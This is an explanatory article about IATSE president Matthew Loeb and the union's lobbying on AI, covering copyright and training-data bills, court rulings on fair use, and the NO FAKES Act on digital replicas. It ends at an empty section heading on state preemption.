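# Matthew Loeb and IATSE's public policy advocacy on AI regulation

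## Who IATSE represents and how its AI policy began in 2023

The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) is the labour union that represents behind-the-scenes entertainment workers in the United States and Canada, including editors, costumers, animators and stagehands. In film budgeting, they are called below-the-line workers. Matthew D. Loeb is the union's international president. Since 2023, he and the union have pressed US lawmakers and agencies on artificial intelligence, starting with copyright and the use of films and other works to train AI models. In 2024 they took up digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Since 2025 they have also defended state AI laws against federal attempts to override them.

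Stagehands from eleven cities founded the union in New York in 1893, according to the Department for Professional Employees' profile *International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees*. IATSE (2026) says it has over 170,000 members, who work in film and television production, live events, broadcast and trade shows. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to the US Senate on the union's behalf, Vanessa Holtgrewe (2023) gave the same figure and counted at least 80 crafts. She admitted that this range made it hard to describe in full how AI affects the members, and most of her examples came from film and television.

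Loeb worked as a scenic artist on films such as *Malcolm X* and has led the union since 2008. On July 31, 2025, delegates to its convention in Honolulu re-elected him to another four-year term. He ran unopposed, and IATSE sets no term limits for its presidents, according to TheWrap's *Matthew Loeb Secures Another Term as IATSE International President at Union Convention*. By IATSE's count, 982 delegates attended, the most in its history. Their resolutions included one supporting protections and training to soften the effects of AI on entertainment workers.

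As president, Loeb signs the union's main contract with the Hollywood studios, and he created its AI commission. His own statements on AI from 2023 are short, and other people do much of the union's talking to government. Tyler McIntosh, the political and legislative director, went to the White House on June 30, 2023, when Biden administration officials met union leaders to discuss AI. Holtgrewe, an assistant director in the film and television department, wrote the Senate statement that November. The union also does some of its advocacy through coalitions, in the coalitions' names.

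### Why crews who own no films care about copyright

The employers of IATSE members hold the copyright in the films and programmes the members make. The union's interest in copyright comes from residuals, which are paid long after the crew has finished work on a film.

A studio owns the film its crew makes and can license it, for instance to a streaming service whose subscribers pay to watch. Under the contract that IATSE and the studios agreed in 2024, the studio must pay 5.4 per cent of its receipts from such a licence (3.6 per cent for most feature-length animation) into the Motion Picture Industry Pension and Health Plans. Such payments, due when someone reuses a film or programme, are called residuals. The negotiators used the example of Movielink, an early online film service. If Columbia Pictures licensed a film to Movielink, the studio would calculate the residual on the whole licence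 fee. On a fee of $1 million, the plans would receive $54,000, less any reduction allowed when part of the crew worked outside the contract.

All of this money goes into funds that IATSE shares with the Teamsters' studio drivers and several building-trades unions, rather than to crew members as cheques. Employers also contribute to those funds for each hour worked, but these contributions shrink when production stops, as it did during the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, while older films keep earning money. In its summary of the 2024 contract, IATSE (2024) presented a new residual on high-budget streaming dramas as income for the health plan "independent of the volume of work at any given time". Such income would matter more if generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on existing examples, reduced the hours that crews work.

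All of this depends on the licence, which depends on copyright. A service pays the studio because it may not show the film without permission, and the plans get 5.4 per cent of that payment. If someone copies the film without paying, the plans get nothing. Holtgrewe made this argument to the senators and called AI "the next frontier of large-scale online piracy". IATSE used nearly the same words in its federal agenda for 2024, directly after demanding that Congress narrow online platforms' legal protection when their users post pirated material. In the union's view, developers who copy films without a licence do the same damage as pirates.

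One weakness in the argument is that the streaming clause ties the 5.4 per cent to exhibition. The money is due when people pay to watch a film or watch it free with advertisements. A developer that licenses a film to train an AI model does not show it to anyone, so it is not clear that the studio would owe the plans anything under that clause. Strong copyright would let the studio charge for the licence, but whether the crew shared in the fee would probably depend on what IATSE won in bargaining, or on a law that gave workers their own claim.

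Studio residuals also don't matter equally to every member. IATSE (2024) counted roughly 45,000 workers under the Hollywood contract, most in Los Angeles, and about 25,000 more under a companion agreement for film and television crews elsewhere in the country. The Los Angeles Times, in *What's in the new IATSE deal* (2024), put the Hollywood number closer to 50,000. By either count, most of the union's members work under other agreements, and a stagehand who builds concert stages depends less on film licences than an editor does.

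The Department for Professional Employees (DPE), a coalition of unions that includes IATSE, put residuals at over $2.8 billion in 2021 in *DPE's Response to the U.S. Copyright Office AI Study's Request for Information* (2023). That total covers five unions: IATSE, the American Federation of Musicians, the Directors Guild of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, East. DPE did not break it down, so it shows the scale of residuals across much of the industry but not IATSE's share.

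### The commission and the Core Principles

Loeb announced the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence on May 11, 2023 (Below the Line, 2023). Hollywood's writers had just gone on strike, and AI would be the last issue resolved in both their strike and the actors' strike that followed. IATSE's studio contract was due to expire the next summer.

The commission would bring together members and officials from across the union with experts from universities and the technology industry to study how AI might change the jobs under IATSE's jurisdiction. It would also consider what changes to contracts, laws and training would give workers a fair share of any productivity gains. IATSE (2023) expected findings and recommendations by the end of July, when its executive board was to meet.

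In the announcement, Loeb compared AI with the arrival of sound in silent film and of colour in black-and-white film. He said the commission was part of the union's commitment to "embracing new technologies", and that the union would train its members for the change and see that it put the interests of entertainment workers first. The comparison is hopeful, because film still needed crews to record sound and light for colour, whereas generative AI may do some of the work itself. Holtgrewe repeated Loeb's words to the Senate six months later but was more pessimistic. She wrote that AI already helped scenic designers and concept artists, but that studios now wanted to use generative AI in ways that posed "an existential threat to certain jobs". She could imagine studios hiring animators as freelancers only to edit what AI had produced, or using AI in place of art directors and costume designers.

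On July 5, IATSE released its *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023), which made the union's specific requests to Congress. In the announcement, Loeb said that the stakes were high for members "in all crafts" and that the union's efforts were well under way, although much remained to do. Neither this statement nor his earlier one asked Congress for anything specific.

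The document has eight points, several of which concern the union's own work. It opens with a promise to act on every front, from research to bargaining. IATSE undertook to find out which crafts and local unions AI would affect first, and planned to define the various things called AI clearly enough for lawmakers and negotiators to write enforceable rules. (The research continues: in late 2026 IATSE appointed its first technology officer and then began a joint study of AI with the Mozilla Foundation.) The union believes members have a right to training when AI changes their jobs. It also planned to organise workers in new AI-related occupations and cooperate with allies at home and abroad, including the British union BECTU. The language is firmer on employment. IATSE holds that people who work with AI should have the same rights as people who do not, that employers should not use the technology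 to get round the union, and that AI "should not lead to job losses".

For lawmakers the union started from the general aim of keeping copyright and other intellectual property laws strong. It then listed four things that it wanted policy to do:

- secure fair pay for entertainment workers when AI systems use their work for training or development, or to generate new works;
- put the people in the creative process first, and protect the owners of intellectual property from theft;
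- make the use of AI and machine-learning systems more transparent;
- prevent legal loopholes that individuals, companies or organisations could exploit, whether in the United States, in Canada or elsewhere.

IATSE tied none of these to a particular bill, and very different laws could satisfy them. Paying workers and protecting owners can also conflict, because in film the owners are the workers' employers. If a studio licensed its whole library to an AI developer, nothing would have been stolen, but its crews might still receive none of the money. The 2024 agenda was more specific about transparency, which by then included the data sets that developers use to train generative AI.

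None of the four aims concerns job losses. IATSE opposed them in the same document but did not ask Congress there to prevent them, and Holtgrewe told the senators that their most pressing task was to maintain strong copyright law. The union looked to its contracts to protect jobs. It held that employers must bargain over AI's effects on working conditions, and it demanded that they disclose their use of AI even where no law required it. It called bargaining "the primary way" to spare workers a wait for legislation that "could take years or may never come at all". This reliance on bargaining helps to explain why the document's legislative programme is so brief.

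Under the 2024 studio contract, which expires on July 31, 2027, studios may require crew to work with AI systems. They may not require a worker to provide prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee, and they need a worker's consent before scanning their face or voice for a film. When members ratified the deal, Loeb welcomed its "critical protections" against displacement. However, an arbitrator who finds a breach of the AI article cannot prohibit or restrict the use of an AI system.

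### The coalitions

The Core Principles also named the allies IATSE meant to work with on AI. IATSE does much of its advocacy through two of them, the Human Artistry Campaign and DPE, whose memberships differ.

The Human Artistry Campaign began on March 16, 2023, two months before Loeb's commission. *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), published by the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, lists more than 40 initial members. They included unions such as SAG-AFTRA and the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey, as well as associations of record companies and publishers. DPE and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, were also members. IATSE was not listed under its own name, but by July it described itself as a member and supported the campaign's seven principles.

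Those principles are more detailed than IATSE's four aims. Under them, developers should obtain permission and a licence for every copyrighted work they train on, and keep complete records of what they use. Governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI, and copyright should protect only what humans create. Creators should also take part when governments make AI policy. The campaign includes both companies that own rights and people who work for them, so it has little reason to settle how the two should divide a training fee. For a film, the studio would give the permission the campaign demands. The campaign had grown to 180 organisations by January 2026, according to Hypebot's *Musicians 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign Launches*.

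The Department for Professional Employees (DPE) is a coalition of 24 national unions within the AFL-CIO, 12 of which represent people in the arts, entertainment and media. According to DPE, those 12 form the Arts, Entertainment, and Media Industries (AEMI) coalition, through which they coordinate on public policy and on bargaining with employers they share. IATSE is a member, alongside unions for actors, directors, musicians and others. Their interests overlap but also differ, since an actor's face and voice are part of what the actor sells, which is rarely true of a costumer. DPE acknowledged these differences in its 2023 response to the Copyright Office, saying that individual unions would file their own comments on their particular concerns.

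IATSE therefore shares the positions that DPE takes, though it may not have written them and might have worded them differently. The distinction is not always clear. When Holtgrewe set out copyright policy for the Senate in November 2023, she mostly quoted the comments that DPE had sent to the Copyright Office on October 30, and she introduced them as "our jointly held positions".

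## Copyright and AI training: from the 2023 comments to the bills of 2026

The comments that Holtgrewe quoted to the senators give the fullest account of what IATSE wants from copyright law. DPE's president, Jennifer Dorning, submitted them on behalf of the coalition's unions after the US Copyright Office invited comments on August 30, 2023, for a study of copyright and AI. Holtgrewe said that IATSE had given the study "formal input", but she cited only DPE's filing. DPE said that some of its unions were sending their own comments, including on the rights of "other craftspersons". That could describe IATSE's members, but DPE didn't name the unions, so it is unclear whether IATSE also filed separately.

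### What the unions told the Copyright Office

US law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, with an exception for fair use. To decide whether a copy is fair, a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

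The Department for Professional Employees (DPE) argued that developers infringe copyright when they copy works to train AI, even if they never share the copies or make anything from them. It also thought a straight copy had a weak claim to fair use, since it adds no new meaning and takes something the developer would otherwise have to buy. DPE therefore opposed any widening of fair use and any special standard for AI. It objected to Japan's copyright exemption, which it said covers commercial uses and does not even require lawful access to the work. It also objected to Britain's, although that exemption is limited to non-commercial research and requires lawful access.

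DPE wanted developers to ask permission before training on copyrighted work. Under an opt-out system, they could train on any film whose owner had not objected, which DPE said would put the burden on owners and leave them open to exploitation. Union members would be even worse off, it said, because they would have "no enforcement rights". But crew members lack those rights under a permission system too, since a costumer cannot refuse a licence for a film that belongs to the studio.

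A compulsory licence would guarantee some payment, but DPE rejected it as well. It pointed to the existing schemes for musical compositions and some cable television, which critics say underprice the works and deny owners the right to refuse. DPE wanted fees set in an open market, with unions rather than a new collecting body managing any collective licensing for their members. It did not discuss the US licence that lets online radio services play sound recordings. By law, 5 per cent of its royalties go to session musicians and backing singers, who rarely own the recordings. Congress could include a similar share for film crews in a compulsory licence for AI training, which would give them more than a requirement to get permission would on its own.

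DPE also wanted developers, and anyone who assembles training data for them, to keep and disclose records of the works they use. It cited the comedian Sarah Silverman, who had to rely on ChatGPT's detailed summary of her book in trying to prove that OpenAI had trained the system on it. DPE said watermarks would not solve the problem because people can strip them out. It wanted courts to award damages and costs if a "harmed party or labor union" could show that a developer had used a work without recording it. This was DPE's only proposal that would have given unions a legal claim of their own.

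Finally, DPE opposed copyright in material that AI produces with little human control. It regarded a prompt as at most an idea, which copyright does not protect. It still supported protection for people who shape AI output closely enough to make it their own work. In January 2025, the Copyright Office similarly concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as the author.

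### Holtgrewe's additions at the Senate forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the November 29, 2023, forum with three other senators. Holtgrewe warned about jobs and asked Congress to guarantee the fair pay for AI uses that the Core Principles had called for. She also asked it to stop developers from scraping copyrighted works from the internet without permission from "rightsholders", who in film are mainly her members' employers. She did not explain how Congress should connect the two demands.

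Holtgrewe also praised President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. In it, Biden promised workers a say in how AI develops, including through collective bargaining, and told the Copyright Office to recommend further action once it finished its study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Holtgrewe quoted the demand for training records in DPE's comments but not the proposal to let unions seek damages.

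### From principles to bills

In April 2024, Loeb endorsed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which had been introduced by Adam Schiff, then a Democratic member of the House from California. IATSE thanked Schiff for inviting its members' input in the drafting but did not say which parts of the text they had influenced. Loeb said that employers should need their workers' consent to bring in new technology, and that crews should receive fair pay when AI systems use their work. He said the bill would make training sets transparent and "empower IATSE workers to enforce their rights".

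The bill was much narrower than Loeb's demands. It would have required disclosure, but it would not have given crews a say over AI at work or any payment. In film, studios own most of the copyrights it would have helped to enforce. Crews could have used the disclosures in bargaining, and DPE had given this as a reason for wanting searchable records.

The union's lobbying priorities became more specific over the next two years. IATSE's *Federal Issue Agenda* for 2024 set out general aims on AI but named no AI bills, and it had a separate section of demands about online piracy. The 2025 agenda dropped that section and backed three AI bills. It also added "future job opportunities" to the health and pension benefits that IATSE said theft of copyrighted works endangered. The 2026 agenda kept the same wording on AI but replaced Schiff's bill with the CLEAR Act, which he had introduced as a senator.

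| Bill | What a developer would have to do | Agendas | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in its training data before releasing a model | 2025 | Lapsed when the last Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act | File a similar notice with the Copyright Office | 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
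| Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act | Reveal which of a copyright owner's works it used, if the owner obtains a subpoena | 2025 and 2026 | Introduced in both houses |
| AI Labeling Act | Make its system label the content it generates as AI-made | 2025 and 2026 | First introduced in 2023; IATSE gave no number for a current version |

The TRAIN Act had not advanced beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The only enacted law it listed was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

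For crews, the CLEAR Act would probably be more useful than the TRAIN Act. It would require a developer to file its notice whether or not anyone asked, and a union could use the information. Under the TRAIN Act, only a copyright owner could start the process, so an editor who suspected that a developer had trained on her film would have to persuade the studio to act. The AI Labeling Act, which concerns a model's output, might help crews if audiences prefer films made by people, but it would not tell anyone whose work the model was trained on.

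None of these bills would require a developer to get permission or pay anyone. For permission and payment, IATSE relies on existing copyright law and its contracts. IATSE does ask Congress in its agendas to protect jobs directly, but in a section on film production moving abroad. In 2025 and 2026 the union sought a federal tax incentive for American productions, and said its members had lost the equivalent of 16,000 full-time jobs between 2022 and 2024.

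### The Copyright Office's report and the attempt to dismiss its head

In May 2025 the Copyright Office published the third part of its AI study, on training. The Office concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the facts of each case. In its view, developers go beyond fair use when they make commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce material that competes with the originals, especially if they obtained those works illegally.

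IATSE's *Three US Policy Developments Regarding Artificial Intelligence for Behind-the-Scenes Entertainment Workers* called the report "comprehensive, balanced, and common-sense" and said that its conclusion echoed the union's own position. But IATSE treats scraping copyrighted works without permission as theft, while the Copyright Office left room for some unlicensed training to be fair use. The Office's opinion does not bind the courts.

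The day after the report appeared, the Trump administration tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. IATSE said the dismissal did not appear lawful, because she works for the legislative branch, and called for her reinstatement. It acknowledged that the motive was unclear but said, without giving evidence, that it would not be surprised to learn that "tech billionaires" had used their influence.

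Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed her to return to work while the case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In January 2026 the justices deferred a decision until they had ruled on two other cases about the president's power to dismiss officials, leaving unresolved whether her dismissal was lawful.

### What the courts have decided

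By June 2026, only three trial courts had ruled directly on whether AI training is fair use, according to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill on training data. Two of the cases involved generative AI, and the judges in both rejected a central part of DPE's reasoning.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied while developing its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. The judge called training "quintessentially transformative" and ruled it fair use. DPE had argued almost the opposite, that a pure copy transforms nothing. The judge did not, however, excuse the pirated copies, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly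 $3,000 a book. The judge delayed approval of the settlement in May 2026, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that approval came in July.

IATSE's comparison of AI with piracy is therefore strongest when a developer takes films from pirate sites. *Bartz* favours a developer that buys lawful copies and trains on them.

*Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) is more encouraging for the unions, even though Meta won. The judge ruled against the 13 authors because they presented no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would hurt the market for their books. He thought plaintiffs with better evidence would often win, since a model trained on books can produce almost endless competing books. That resembles IATSE's fear that AI will replace what its members make. However, the fair use test covers harm to the market for the works, not for labour. A studio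 could argue that AI-made films were reducing its sales, but an art director could not win a copyright case by showing that AI had reduced her hours.

The third dispute produced the first ruling on AI training from a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and said that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar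 purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner.

This supports DPE's view that AI needs no special fair use standard. It is less helpful on generative AI, because Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions and did not write new text. The Third Circuit's rulings also do not bind courts in California or New York, where much of the generative AI litigation is taking place. Lawyers still expect the reasoning to be tested there soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Not every group that speaks for authors welcomed the decision. Authors Alliance called it "a Disservice to Fair Use" in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

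A federal judge in New York is now considering the question in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. In an October brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) urged him to reject the company's fair use defence. It argued that training is not transformative and that developers can already buy licences in a working market, much as DPE had said three years earlier.

Google takes the opposite position, arguing that copyright law should apply only when a model's output copies a particular work. In a June 2026 policy paper, it compared training on public web data to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). If the courts agree with Google, studios will find it harder to charge for training on their films, and crews will be unlikely to receive a share of the fees.

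### A studio that trains on its own films

Even if the unions won every one of these cases, a studio could still train a model on films it already owns and use it to produce set designs that its art department would once have drawn. Because the studio holds the copyright, it would not need permission or a fair use defense. A notice under the CLEAR Act might list the films, but the art directors would already know which ones they worked on. The TRAIN Act would entitle only the copyright holder, in this case the studio itself, to ask which works were used. California's AB 412 would exempt the model. The crew would receive nothing for the training, and only a contract could protect their jobs, because copyright law would not.

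DPE knew that studios could do this. In its 2023 comments, it cited Disney's use of its own earlier footage of Harrison Ford to make *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* as an example of how easily studios could keep records when they work with their own material. It did not treat this use as a gap in copyright protection.

IATSE's best reply is that copyright is meant to stop outsiders from taking films without paying, and that the union then bargains with the studio over the crew's share. If any developer could train on the films for free, there would be less to bargain over. DPE also argued that employers may be legally obliged to negotiate over uses of AI that significantly affect pay and working conditions. IATSE will have a chance to seek payment for training before its studio contract expires in July 2027.

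Under the unions' position on authorship, even a studio that owned all its training data would also have a financial reason to keep people in creative jobs. If it replaced most of its crew with a model, it might have no copyright in much of the resulting film. Others could then copy those parts freely, and a streaming service would have less reason to pay for a licence. This protection for jobs is limited, because DPE accepts copyright in AI material that people have shaped closely enough. A director and a few artists might be enough to secure the copyright, without the costume designers or editors the studio used to hire.

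Holtgrewe's demand to the Senate would go further. She asked Congress to ensure that workers are paid when AI systems train on their work, and did not limit this to developers who lack the owner's permission. Read literally, her demand would cover the studio's own model, but none of the four bills IATSE has backed would make the studio pay.

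## Digital replicas and the NO FAKES Act, 2024 to 2026

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would give each person ownership of the right to their own digital replica, whereas the studio owns the copyright in a film. People could sue over replicas they had not agreed to. The bill's sponsors released a draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). IATSE's coalitions have backed it since 2024, but the union has not made it one of its own priorities.

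### The right and who could be sued

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a replacement for the bill's whole text from lead sponsors Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, defines a digital replica as a newly created, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. It might show an actor in a scene she never played, or alter a real performance so much that its fundamental character changes. Remixing or remastering a recording with the copyright owner's permission does not count as making a replica.

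Everyone, famous or not, would have the right. People could license it during their lifetime but not sell it, and would keep it even in bankruptcy. An adult's licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. Those rules would not apply to a licence under a union contract that addresses digital replicas, which would leave unions free to bargain over the terms. After a person's death, the heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years, as long as they kept making authorised public use of the voice or likeness.

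A person or company would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Making one in private would not create liability, so an editor who built a replica on a studio's orders would probably not be liable when the studio released it. The bill would also cover anyone who distributes a tool designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, but it would not make the developer of a general-purpose AI system liable merely because users could produce replicas with it. This may help explain why OpenAI, a defendant in the copyright cases, endorses the bill.

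The person depicted could sue, as could a record company that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist. The bill did not list unions among those who could sue, but a union could send a removal notice for a member who authorised it to. Damages would start at $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against a company, and would rise to the victim's actual losses and the violator's profits if those were higher. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Labelling a replica as AI-made would not be a defence.

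### Removal notices and satire

US law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Courts have disagreed about whether the exception covers a person's likeness. The bill would settle this by treating the new right as intellectual property. A platform could still avoid liability by promptly removing replicas after receiving a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads of the same file.

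*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) traces this procedure to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal law under which copyright owners ask platforms to take down pirated material. IATSE has long complained that the Act's version of the procedure protects platforms too much.

The main change in the May 2026 revision was a way for the person who posted the material to object to its removal. They would have to sign a counter-notice in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and agree that a federal court could hear the case. Unless the complainant sued, the platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, but it would not have to. Anyone who knowingly made a false claim in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. The revision also exempted non-profit libraries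 and archives, along with non-commercial activity by accredited non-profit educational institutions, and made technical changes for music streaming services.

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses. A biographical film could include some fiction, but it could not use a replica to falsely imply that the real person had taken part. None of these exceptions would cover sexually explicit replicas.

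Critics doubt that the exceptions would work in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The procedure partly supports this concern, because a platform would have to respond to a complaint long before any court decided whether a video was satire. The complainant would need only a good-faith belief that no exception applied, while the satirist would need a notary and would have to be willing to face a lawsuit. A two-week delay could also leave satire about the news out of date. The penalty for false notices would deter some abuse, but only if the satirist could afford to pursue it.

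### The bill's progress in the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, although some members still had concerns about free speech. By then it had eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors, including Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the CLEAR Act. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on June 24, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Donaldson noted that the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill.

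On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He said it was not ready and might cover satire from outlets like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that, after hearings, technical review and committee votes, it was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill in Congress. Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn, but the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by January 3, 2027.

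### How far IATSE supports it

The Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *AEMI Letter in Support of the NO FAKES Act* (2024), dated August 26, is the clearest link between IATSE and the bill. In it, Jennifer Dorning urged senators on behalf of the AEMI coalition to co-sponsor the version then before them. She called protection against unauthorised replicas "critically important" for members "who earn their livelihoods through their voices and likenesses", and said that union members had already suffered sexual deepfakes and commercial misuse of their likenesses. IATSE shares this position as a member of the coalition, but Dorning was describing performers and did not mention crews.

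The AFL-CIO also asked senators to co-sponsor the 2024 bill. In *Letter Supporting Legislation That Would Protect Artists from AI and Other Technologies*, Calemine likewise based the federation's case on artists "whose voice and likeness are their livelihood", while noting that the bill would protect everyone.

DPE, the AFL-CIO and the Human Artistry Campaign endorsed the 2026 version, according to the sponsors' list of supporters in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). IATSE is not on the list. SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians, which both represent performers, are listed under their own names. The Directors Guild and the Writers Guild of America, East, whose members mostly work off camera, are also missing.

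IATSE's own lobbying follows the same pattern. Its federal agendas for 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not include the NO FAKES Act, though the 2025 and 2026 agendas name several AI bills. The bill is also absent from a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that IATSE's Tyler McIntosh signed on July 6, less than three weeks after the committee vote. The report lists support for the same three AI bills as IATSE's 2026 agenda, as well as reform of the section of copyright law that contains the removal procedure on which the NO FAKES Act is modelled.

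None of this suggests that IATSE opposes the bill. The lobbying report also has a general entry for copyright and AI, and a union that supports a bill through a coalition may see no need to lobby for it separately. But it would be wrong to say that IATSE has promoted the NO FAKES Act in its own name, as it has the CLEAR Act.

### Why performers lead and crews follow

SAG-AFTRA is close to IATSE in size, with about 160,000 members, but has been far more prominent. In April 2024, the same month Loeb endorsed Schiff's bill on training data, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, testified to the Senate for the NO FAKES Act. In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), he called it a matter of "existential importance" to members' livelihoods. He argued that without a federal property right, performers could neither control replicas of themselves nor successfully demand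 payment for them.

Crabtree-Ireland had also been the victim of a deepfake. While SAG-AFTRA members were voting on their 2023 studio contract, someone circulated a fake in which he appeared to urge them to reject the deal he had negotiated. The caption disclosed that it was fake, but many members never read it, and some asked him why he opposed his own contract. His experience supports the sponsors' decision not to accept a disclaimer as a defence. He also warned against broad exemptions for speech and wanted courts to balance the interests in each case, a position that conflicts with that of the bill's civil-liberties critics.

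When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025, Fran Drescher, then SAG-AFTRA's president, described it as the power to say "not my face, not my voice". SAG-AFTRA said the bill would allow members to demand that platforms remove clones and to seek damages from people who intentionally caused harm.

The difference in effort reflects what each union's members sell. A convincing replica can take the place of an actor, while studios hire a costume designer for her designs. She would have the same legal right as the actor, and could use it if someone put her face in a fraudulent advertisement. But if an AI system produced costumes in her style, the bill would give her no claim, because a style of costume is not a voice or visual likeness. Nor would the bill protect a cinematographer's lighting or an editor's sense of timing.

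Digital replicas could still reduce work for crews, although the coalitions' letters do not make this argument. Suppose a film needs two more days of shooting and the lead actor lets the studio use a replica instead. The actor may receive a fee, but the make-up artists, costumers, camera operators and lighting technicians lose two days' pay and employer contributions to their benefit plans. The NO FAKES Act would not help them, because the actor consented. It could encourage such deals by giving studios a clear right to license. Making the replica might create work for some editors and visual effects artists, but probably not for the people who lost the shooting days.

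Requiring actors' consent for replicas could also protect crews indirectly. If actors refused to license replicas, or charged enough for them, a studio might bring the actor back to the set instead, which would require a crew. This protection would depend on what actors and SAG-AFTRA chose to accept, and IATSE would have no vote on it. IATSE's members would probably benefit more from bargaining over when a studio may replace a shoot with a replica than from a right to control their own faces, which their 2024 contract already partly protects.

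### The state laws IATSE has praised

IATSE has spoken more directly in its own name about state laws. In May 2025, while opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, it cited Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act as an example of what states had achieved. Governor Bill Lee signed the act in March 2024, and it took effect that July. Tennessee already treated a person's name, photograph and likeness as property. The new law added the voice and let people sue anyone who publishes or performs their voice without permission, according to Fortune (2024). Lee presented the act as protection for the state's music industry, and it mainly benefits singers and other performers.

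In December 2025, IATSE praised two laws that New York had just adopted, which it said would protect consumers and "boost AI transparency in the film industry". One requires advertisers to disclose when an advertisement features a synthetic performer, an AI-generated figure that looks like a human actor but is not a recognisable real person. The other requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's name, image or likeness.

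The disclosure law is probably the more useful of the two to crews. Synthetic performers need no wardrobe, make-up or lighting, and the NO FAKES Act would not apply to them because they do not imitate particular people. If advertisers expected viewers to dislike the label, some might hire real actors, who need crews. However, the law does not require advertisers to hire anyone, and it covers advertisements, not films.

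The NO FAKES Act would displace state claims over digital replicas in films and other expressive works, except for claims that existed on January 2, 2025, and claims over sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's earlier law would therefore survive, as SAG-AFTRA emphasised when it backed the 2025 version of the bill. New York adopted its two laws 11 months after the cut-off. Its advertising rule would probably be safe because it protects no individual's likeness, but the federal law could override heirs' new claims over replicas in films.

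The coalitions' support for the bill is therefore in tension with IATSE's defence of state AI laws. The two positions are compatible if the union objects only to removing state protection before Congress has provided its own. IATSE took roughly that view in December 2025, when it accepted the need for a national framework but opposed stopping the states before Congress had acted. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right and limit state ones at the same time. But if a new kind of replica later exposed a gap in the federal right, states would have much less room to fill it.

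## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

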